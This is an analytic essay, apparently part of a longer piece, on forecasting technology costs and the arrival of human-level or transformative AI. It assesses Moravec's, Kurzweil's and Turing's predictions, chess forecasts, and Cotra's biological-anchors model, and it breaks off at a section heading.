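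Their model is a random walk with drift. It works with the logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is whatever makes one year better or worse than average. In the more usual method, a forecaster fits a straight line through the past and treats each bad year as a temporary departure from it. In a random walk, a bad year also lowers the forecast for every later year, because each year starts where the last one ended. The shocks add up, so the forecast becomes less certain further into the future, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

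Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they picked a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts.

In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

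*t* + *t*² / *m*

where *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate of the drift. The *t* comes from accumulated shocks. The *t*²/*m* comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that compounds every year. With five past changes, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one. With 33 past changes, it is less than six times as large.

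The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the drift. Epoch AI's 49% is based on 12 quarters of sales, so anyone who extends it for a decade is relying heavily on those quarters being typical.

The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, though the average squared error was about twice what the simplest version predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a term to account for this. They chose its size to match the observed errors, which makes the close fit somewhat less impressive. There was also some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at distances beyond 11 years, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

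The selection of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it had improved, and dropped 13 that had not. They excluded nuclear power, for example, because its costs rose, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to do that.

Dividing an error in cost by the drift gives the error in the date. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of about 15%, so one ordinary bad year delays a crossing by a year and a half. Transistors had larger shocks, of about 24% on the same logarithmic scale, but their drift was about 50%, so an ordinary bad year delays a crossing by only half a year. If the threshold is known, a crossing is therefore easier to date for transistors than for solar panels.

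### When solar power undercuts a rival

Farmer and Lafond used their model to estimate when solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical competing technology. A panel that could generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. They assumed that the competitor's cost started at a third of solar's 2013 cost and on average didn't rise or fall, much as the price of coal has shown no long-term trend for 150 years.

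Solar's cost has to fall by two-thirds, which takes 11 years at 10% a year, so in 2024 solar is equally likely to be cheaper or more expensive than its rival. In the model, if the rival's price never changes, the chance that solar is cheaper is about 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024, 72% in 2030 and 85% in 2038. Even with 33 years of past price changes and a fixed threshold, a forecast of "2024" leaves more than a one-in-four chance that solar is still more expensive in 2030.

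The date when solar power becomes cheaper than coal power is still far easier to forecast than the date of human-level hardware, because both sources supply the same electricity at prices anyone can check. The price of coal has varied by a factor of about three in 150 years. The brain's computing has no market price, and Carlsmith's estimates of how much there is vary by a factor of 10,000. If the price of coal power were that uncertain and the price of solar power fell 10% a year, the crossing date would be uncertain by 92 years.

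Farmer and Lafond name electricity as a favourable case because its unit stays the same over time. Television sets are an unfavourable case because a new set is much better than an old one, and the price alone doesn't reflect the improvement. Computing falls between the two because operations differ in precision.

Even electricity is not a perfect match, because solar farms produce nothing at night and the panels are only part of a plant's cost. Farmer and Lafond therefore compared solar with an imaginary rival instead of coal. *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020) reports that new solar plants began to compete with fossil fuels on raw cost in the mid-2010s, and that prices had fallen faster than almost any credible forecast. This doesn't test the 2024 date, since real power plants differ from the imaginary rival, but it shows that progress can be faster than expected as well as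 slower.

A forecast by calendar year also assumes that production will keep growing as it has in the past. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on the total amount of a product ever made. For solar panels, cost fell 23% with each doubling of total production. If factories had stopped expanding, the production-based forecast would have shown slower progress, while the time-based forecast would have stayed the same. The two forecasts could diverge in the same way for AI chips if demand weakened.

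### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of computer prices are now old enough to check. According to Epoch AI's figures, converted to 16-bit operations, $1,000 bought 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second in early 2023 and about 9 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Operations per second and price | Date forecast | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 |
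| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | By early 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2023 | About 2037, if growth stays at 49% a year |

The $1,000 rows are somewhat generous to the forecasters. They use the manufacturers' peak speeds and the price of the chips without the rest of the computer, and $1,000 buys only a small fraction of one chip.

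The usual account of the first row needs correcting, because machines had passed 10¹³ operations per second by 2002. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, in a sentence the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and gives the actual year as 2008. But TOP500 (2003), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC built and installed in 2002, at 3.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second.

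The Earth Simulator cost far more than Moravec's limit, at $250 million to $350 million according to Virginia Tech Magazine. But in 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that TOP500 measured at 1.03 × 10¹³ calculations per second. It cost $5.2 million according to R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003), and about $6 million according to Moravec. Both prices are well below his limit, so the hardware he forecast arrived at least six years before his deadline.

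Moravec's later forecast, 10¹⁴ operations for $1,000 in the 2020s, also held up. The writer Gwern noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue that Moravec's chart included several trend lines. The steepest reached the threshold around 2020 and the others towards the end of the decade, so reaching it in about 2026 falls between them. Grace converts Moravec's figure to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and by that measure $1,000 already bought enough computing power by early 2023.

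Moravec came to doubt this forecast. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he estimated that personal computers were a million times too weak to match a brain, and that the gap would close in two or three more decades at the current pace. He revised the article for Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which the magazine put online in 2009. By then a home computer could perform 10,000 MIPS and the gap had shrunk to a factor of 10,000, but he still expected closing it to take another 20 or 30 years, which moved the date back by about a decade. Both versions gave 2050 as the year by which robot brains would start to rival human intelligence.

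Moravec lowered the growth rate because he believed reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, and this made his forecast worse. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown, and Moravec's own two articles are evidence against one. The gap had shrunk a hundredfold in about nine years, and at that pace the remaining factor of 10,000 would take 18 more, ending in 2026.

Kurzweil's forecast was much less accurate. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a twentieth-anniversary essay on *The Singularity Is Near*, reports that by his forecast $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, and that his own later data fall short by a factor of 100. On Epoch AI's figures, the shortfall was closer to a factor of 300 in early 2023 and still more than 100 at the end of 2025. Closing the remaining gap would take about 12 years at 49% growth a year, and Epoch AI's confidence interval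 for the growth rate gives a date between 2035 and 2041. Google's most cost-effective chip in the data does about two and a half times better than the average, but it would still fall short by a factor of more than 40, even at Epoch AI's price for it, which is what Google pays its suppliers.

Kurzweil's figure for the mid-2040s, 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, is much further out of reach. Steady growth of 49% a year would let $1,000 buy about 2 × 10¹⁷ by the end of 2045, several hundred million times less than his figure. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the likely figure lower, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, and gives 10¹⁹ as the most anyone could hope for. Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), still relies on exponential growth in price-performance but, according to the essay, gives no new figures for it.

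## Whether enough computing is enough for AI

Moravec's forecast of computer prices held up well. The sufficiency premise implies that hardware that cheap should make AI possible. His evidence for the premise came mostly from his own field, robot vision, where programs improved as researchers got faster machines.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

In his 1998 essay, Moravec matched what vision programs could do with the speed of the computers that ran them.

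| Speed in MIPS | What a vision program can do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road, as the self-driving Navlab vehicles did |
| 1,000 | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs of the time could already find objects in clutter, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take under four seconds.

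Programs that read text and recognized speech improved in a similar way. Good print-reading programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, as common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

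Moravec used the same relation to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A Vax computer provided 1 MIPS for $100,000 in the early 1980s, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did the same. After that the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were soon driving across the country.

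Chess is a rough comparison group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, so chess programs escaped the freeze in computing power and improved throughout those thirty years.

This is good evidence that a shortage of computing had held some fields back, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. Sphinx II, for example, learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Faster computers made that practical, but someone also had to invent the method and collect the recordings.

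In his exchange with Moravec, Hanson argued that the examples were also a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because progress in those fields seemed limited by computing power. They worked on problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in their programs, where faster machines might not help. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

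Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would supply the knowledge too, and Moravec partly conceded the point. He wrote that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, and maintained only that computing was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". But a threshold forecast is about the time when computing is no longer scarce. Even if better hardware speeds up a field while computing is scarce, something else may hold the field back later.

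### Could a slow computer have shown the way?

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that computers were a million times too weak to match an intelligent nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo from the files of his adviser John McCarthy, disputes that this much power would be enough and that AI needs it. According to the memo, existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and existing computers might already be adequate if programmed well enough. The memo grants, however, that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

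It also proposes a test. Moravec estimated that his laboratory's computer could process one image as thoroughly as the human visual system in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. He had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that did in two days what the visual system does in a tenth of a second.

Nobody had such a program, and Moravec's paper suggests why. He wanted powerful machines so that researchers could try competing schemes and learn from the results. Someone who waits two days for each image gets very few tries. This is a reasonable argument for better hardware, but the hardware only helps researchers look for the right program, and a chart of computer prices can't show how many tries they will need.

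Moravec's argument is most convincing for the senses. In *ripples and puddles*, he allows that a shortage of ideas could plausibly explain why reasoning programs failed, but calls that explanation "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, more than the computers of the time could handle even before interpreting any of it.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* breaks the date of human-level AI into three factors:

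- how much computing is available at each date
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms at each date
- how much computing it takes to build AI with a given amount of knowledge

The first is easy to put on a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about the third. AI becomes feasible when

computing available at time *t* ≥ computing required, given what people know at time *t*

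As knowledge grows, the requirement on the right falls. A forecast like Moravec's replaces it with a fixed number taken from the brain.

Suppose AI requires a million times more computing than we have today, and hardware improves tenfold every four years. If the requirement stays fixed, the wait is 24 years. If better algorithms also cut the requirement tenfold every four years, the wait is only 12. But if we don't know whether the gap today is a factor of a thousand or a trillion, the wait could be anywhere from 6 to 24 years even with both kinds of progress, and we rarely know how fast algorithms are improving either.

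Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum IQ.

He is confident, however, that a mind could need less computing than a human brain, and gives three reasons:

1. Neurons are slow. Most fire far fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception and has to do huge numbers of things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them one after another, but parallel hardware can't always speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.
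2. Neurons are noisy. Precise operations can imitate imprecise ones much more easily than the reverse. Adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors.
3. Evolution had little time to refine general intelligence. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computing than physics requires, and the software for general intelligence is much newer than neurons.

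The point about slow neurons is the most persuasive, because it identifies tasks that a computer could do with fewer operations. The energy figure is weaker evidence, because a brain that uses too much energy on each operation may still use no more operations than it needs. The three reasons make it likely that AI could arrive before computers match the brain, but they don't show how much earlier, because none of them shows how many fewer operations a computer would need.

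The imaginary Moravec in the dialogue replies that evolution found intelligence blindly, so engineers with equal computing power should be able to build it without too much trouble. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same theory, the supercomputers of the time should have matched the vision and agility of spiders. The real Moravec would have said that nobody let roboticists use supercomputers.

Moravec's forecasts for ordinary robots are a fairer test. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected computer power to grow a thousandfold in the next decade and make reptile-like senses and movement possible. The computing available to a robotics program grew about 500-fold between 1990 and 1998, which was on schedule, but by 1998 he had moved his forecast for lizard-like robots to 2010, about nine years later than he first expected.

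### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's dialogue opens with Moravec announcing that *Mind Children* (1988) projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, Christiano called this a probable misreading, because the sentence he quoted gives a date only for the supercomputer. Gwern made a similar point about Moravec's later essay, in which cheap computing is a prerequisite for serious research. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo relayed that the book's relevant section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028.

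Other evidence supports the objectors. The description of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* also gives forty years for machines to equal humans. By the time he wrote the book, Moravec had given up on an AI supercomputer and expected his $10,000 machine to be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised a bad argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten more years pass. That could explain a difference between the two works, but the forty-year forecast was already in the 1988 work. The date in the dialogue seems to come from what Yudkowsky thought Moravec's premises implied.

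In the 1970s Moravec hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", and that hope failed when nobody built the necessary computer. Yudkowsky can't count the 2028 date as a failure, because it hasn't passed yet. But his three factors don't depend on this history, since a forecast for 2028 needs an estimate of the required computing just as much as one for 2010.

### Does most progress come from hardware?

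Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of AI, defended Moravec's general approach in the same discussion. He argued that AI progress has come from computing, human research and time. Computing has grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware probably accounts for more of the progress. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that would be hopeless on small machines. He therefore gave computing "pride of place" in forecasts without treating it as the only input.

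Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, since even a constant number produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether anyone believed that more hardware alone would let old methods match new ones, and whether programs in the style of ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, could ever compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

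Mark Xu, another AI alignment researcher, suggested that each algorithm works well only within a certain range of computing. Beyond that range, extra hardware does little, and researchers need a new algorithm to make further progress. If they always find one soon after the hardware becomes available, ability will rise with computing even though hardware isn't enough by itself. This would explain why Moravec's table looks so orderly. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation between computing and ability would hold across a series of very different algorithms.

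Her doubt matters for predicting dates because a threshold forecast assumes that the next algorithm will come quickly, even at a level of ability no machine has reached. Xu's account fits a history in which new algorithms always came quickly, but that history doesn't cover this level of ability. Shulman acknowledged in 2021 that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts. He still thought the forecasting methods looked good for such a hard problem, because an AI boom had begun at roughly the amounts of computing Moravec had pointed to.

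### Turing's billion bits

Alan Turing made one of the earliest threshold forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He doubted that these computers would need to be faster than the machines of 1950.

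A billion bits is 125 megabytes. According to the list of computers accompanying Moravec's essay, the $10 million Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had about sixteen times that much memory. A $2,950 desktop computer of 1997 had 64 megabytes, about half of Turing's figure, and desktops with 128 megabytes were common by about 2000. Ordinary buyers could therefore get this much memory just when Turing had expected machines to play the game well.

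The programs took another quarter of a century. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in a controlled study of the full game with an interrogator, a person and a machine. After five-minute conversations, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time.

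Turing's storage estimate was also far too low for the methods that eventually worked. The version of Llama 3.1 in the study has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times his estimate. Turing could still be right that a program can play as well in 10⁹ bits, but he was wrong about when people would know how to write one.

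Turing correctly saw that the difficulty was mainly one of programming. He calculated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Researchers instead had to discover how to make a machine learn most of the program from text.

### Why chess was easier to forecast

In chess, people had measured how ability depends on computing before a machine beat the world champion. Players and programs are rated on the same scale, and their ratings predict how often one will beat another. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, ran matches between versions of it that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Looking one half-move further took roughly five or six times as much computing and added about 200 rating points on average, with smaller gains at greater depths.

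Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) used this sort of relation to make a forecast in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second. They projected that a successor examining a billion would gain about 800 points and end up 500 points above the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They thought it might beat him as early as 1992.

Deep Blue, the successor, won in 1997. Moravec records that it examined 200 million positions a second with 256 specialized chips, and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. The forecast was about five years too early and somewhat overestimated the machine's strength. At Deep Blue's speed, the projected line gives a rating more than 300 points above Kasparov's. That lead should have earned it about five points out of six, but it scored three and a half.

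That is still a very good result for a forecast about AI. The long-run figures also agree with the measurements. In Moravec's data, the rating of the best programs rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 250 in the 1990 projection. The long-run figure includes the benefit of better programs, so hardware alone would have produced a smaller gain.

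Later measurements help to separate the effects of hardware and software. In his comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Two decades of better software would have let a team win that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over a factor of 1,000. But when he asked what it would take to reach the playing strength of 2015, software looked far more important, because the old programs improved so little with extra computing.

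Chess forecasters had a good estimate of Yudkowsky's third factor. They knew the champion's rating and could test how much more computing raised a machine's rating, and the basic method of chess programs, searching through possible moves, kept improving as hardware did. Moravec had no such scale for general intelligence. The closest thing was his table of vision programs, which stopped at 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

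### When a crossing brings nothing

The price of enough hardware to match one human brain fell below $100 an hour around 2009, based on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and Grace's hardware prices. Ten years later, nobody had human-level AI. How much should that reduce confidence that hardware is what matters?

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance, before the crossing, that hardware dominates. The chance of AI within ten years of the crossing is 80% if hardware dominates and 10% if it doesn't. The ten years pass without AI.

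- The chance that hardware dominates and AI still fails to arrive is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
- The chance that hardware doesn't dominate and AI fails to arrive is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- The forecaster's new confidence that hardware dominates is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%.

The fall is large because the forecaster made a bold prediction. If hardware dominance had implied only a 50% chance of AI within ten years, confidence in it would have fallen less, to 36%.

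The calculation also assumes that the crossing happened. Suppose our forecaster gave it only a 30% chance, as AI Impacts did in 2017, and thought AI had a 10% chance of arriving without a crossing under either view. The chance of no AI is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 69%, if hardware dominates, and 90% if it doesn't. Confidence that hardware dominates drops only from 50% to 43%. AI Impacts drew a similarly mild conclusion, calling the absence of AI "some evidence against hardware progress being so important".

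Someone who still believes the hardware argument can also say that 2009 was the wrong date, because the threshold should have been the computing needed to train a program, which is much more than the computing needed to run it. Moravec had already drawn this distinction in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every robot. At Grace's rate, a thousandfold increase takes 12 years, which would move the crossing from 2009 to 2021.

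But $100 an hour is the wrong price for training. A company can copy a trained program onto any number of machines, so it could afford to spend far more on training than one worker earns. The reply therefore invalidates the old date, but to set a new one, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing the training takes and how much someone would spend on it.

Yudkowsky expected this argument. In his dialogue, a character says that Moravec's only mistake was to count the computing needed to run intelligence and leave out the computing needed to create it. Yudkowsky answers that the new calculation has the same flaw as Moravec's. He thinks brains and computers use computing in very different ways, just as they use energy differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He later applies the same objection to a detailed report on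 training by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

The comparison with energy is a good objection to estimating directly from biology how much training AI needs. It is less convincing against forecasts based on measurements of AI systems. Drawing more power doesn't make a chess program play better, but more computing does, and Thompson measured the gain in rating points.

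## Forecasts from the computing needed to train a model

By 2022 a supercomputer in Japan could perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, a hundred times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, but nobody had human-level AI. This may be because a neural network has to be trained on an enormous number of examples before it can do anything useful. GPT-3 runs on a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as an average desktop computer. Training it on such a machine would take tens or hundreds of years, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters therefore moved the threshold from the computing needed to run a brain to the computing needed to train a model as capable as one.

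The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith wrote his study of the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when somebody could afford it.

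### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central calculation has four steps. Rohin Shah, who edited an AI alignment newsletter, describes them in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra released the report.

1. *Speed.* Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, mainly from Carlsmith's work. Paul Christiano had compared machines with their natural counterparts and found that human designs use 100 to 1,000 times more energy. On the other hand, a model does not need every skill that evolution gave our ancestors. Weighing such points, she guessed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
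2. *Size.* From the number of operations that each parameter of a neural network performs per second, she estimated that a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. GPT-3 has about 10¹¹.
3. *Examples.* Larger models need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples. The studies she drew on found powers from 0.37 to 1.39.
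4. *Horizon.* Each example lasts as long as it takes to find out whether the model did well. Cotra called this the effective horizon. It may be a second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, and years for one that learns to do scientific research.

Multiplying these together gives

training compute = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 10¹³ examples × *H* seconds = *H* × 10²⁹ FLOP

where *H* is the effective horizon. Cotra's own estimates centre on a figure ten times higher, probably, Shah thought, because she multiplied whole probability distributions and he multiplied only their midpoints.

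The power of 0.8 makes errors about the brain more serious than they were for Moravec. If the model has to be ten times larger, it also needs 6.3 times as many examples, so training takes 63 times as much computing. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which this formula turns into about seven for training compute. The horizon can add as many as nine more, because nobody knew where *H* should fall between one second and a billion seconds.

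### Six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three biological anchors that depend on this calculation only partly or not at all. She gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it describes the way to train a transformative model with the least computing. The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computing | Median FLOP | Weight |
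|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
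| Evolution | What all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. (The weights are those that Shah and Alexander report. Epoch AI's summary has the short and long horizons the other way round.)

The lifetime anchor estimates the computing needed to train a transformative model from the computing a human brain does as it matures. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for the billion seconds of childhood and early adulthood performs 10²⁴ in total, about as many as the largest training runs of 2020. Cotra raised the estimate to 10²⁸ because engineers usually do worse than nature. She still gave it little weight because it implied that transformative AI was already within reach in 2020, when neural networks had few major economic uses.

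For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by about 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations a second for each. She used the speed of a nematode's brain because these tiny worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The product counts only the computation done by brains, but anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) warned that this omission could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude, which weakens the anchor as an upper limit.

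The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes coding for large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. Machine learning didn't work that way in 2020, and the size of a genome is a poor guide to intelligence. Alexander points out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

### What a developer could afford

Three forecasts determine how soon training runs reach these amounts.

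- *Price.* In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years.
- *Spending.* The most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. She expected spending on a single run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.
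- *Algorithms.* She expected better methods to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.

The table works through these in simplified form. It assumes that better algorithms halve the computing needed every 2.5 years, and that the American economy was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so it can be compared directly with the anchors.

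| Year | Spending on largest run | Operations per dollar | Operations bought | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 million | 10¹⁷ | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³³ |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 8 × 10³⁵ |

Effective compute passes the short-horizon anchor in the late 2030s and the medium-horizon anchor in the mid-2040s, but doesn't reach the long-horizon anchor by 2050. Cotra's full model also limits how far algorithms can improve and treats each anchor as a wide range around its median. It gives a 10% chance that somebody can afford the training run by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about a 78% chance by 2100.

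These dates are for when a training run becomes affordable. Transformative AI might come later if developers still lack the data or suitable training tasks, or earlier if somebody finds a cheaper method. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out, and gave 2050 as her median for transformative AI. She thought other reasonable inputs could move the median anywhere between 2040 and 2080.

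Two revisions within three years gave earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps to develop better AI, so the growth factor rises over time instead of staying fixed. Alexander's follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), reports that this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Cheaper methods and hidden inputs

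Besides objecting that brains and computers use computing differently, Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that estimates like Cotra's are predictably too high. Around 2006, somebody estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was far away. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure, even though he did not know what method researchers would use instead. He argues that researchers look for the most efficient way to reach a goal and rarely forget what they have learned, so by 2040 they would probably be using a method that nobody in 2020 could describe.

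Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving time could represent new methods. He tested the assumption on past results. If the computing needed halves every two to three years, a program using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program of 2016. Similarly, methods from before deep learning should have been able to match any achievement of 2021 with about fifty times the computing it used. He found both conclusions absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

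This is a good objection to treating algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. The gain from better software depends on the level of performance the old methods have to match, as in Christiano's comparison of chess programs. A forecast that uses one rate for every task can therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the results of Cotra's elaborate model followed mostly from the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper, since someone could then eventually afford even an absurd amount of it. He added that the forecast depended heavily on algorithmic progress. Cotra said she had spent the least time on that input, and she relied mainly on one study of image classifiers to estimate it.

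In his 2022 review, Alexander tested the model's sensitivity by changing several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime, evolution and genome anchors and none to the long horizon, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices. He also made algorithms improve faster, so that the computing they need halves every 1.5 years. The median forecast moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

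That test was less reassuring than it looked because the changes partly cancelled each other. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while slower hardware progress and a smaller budget push it back. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to identifying the problem. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra expected, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the halving times of prices and algorithms.

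### Karnofsky's upper bound

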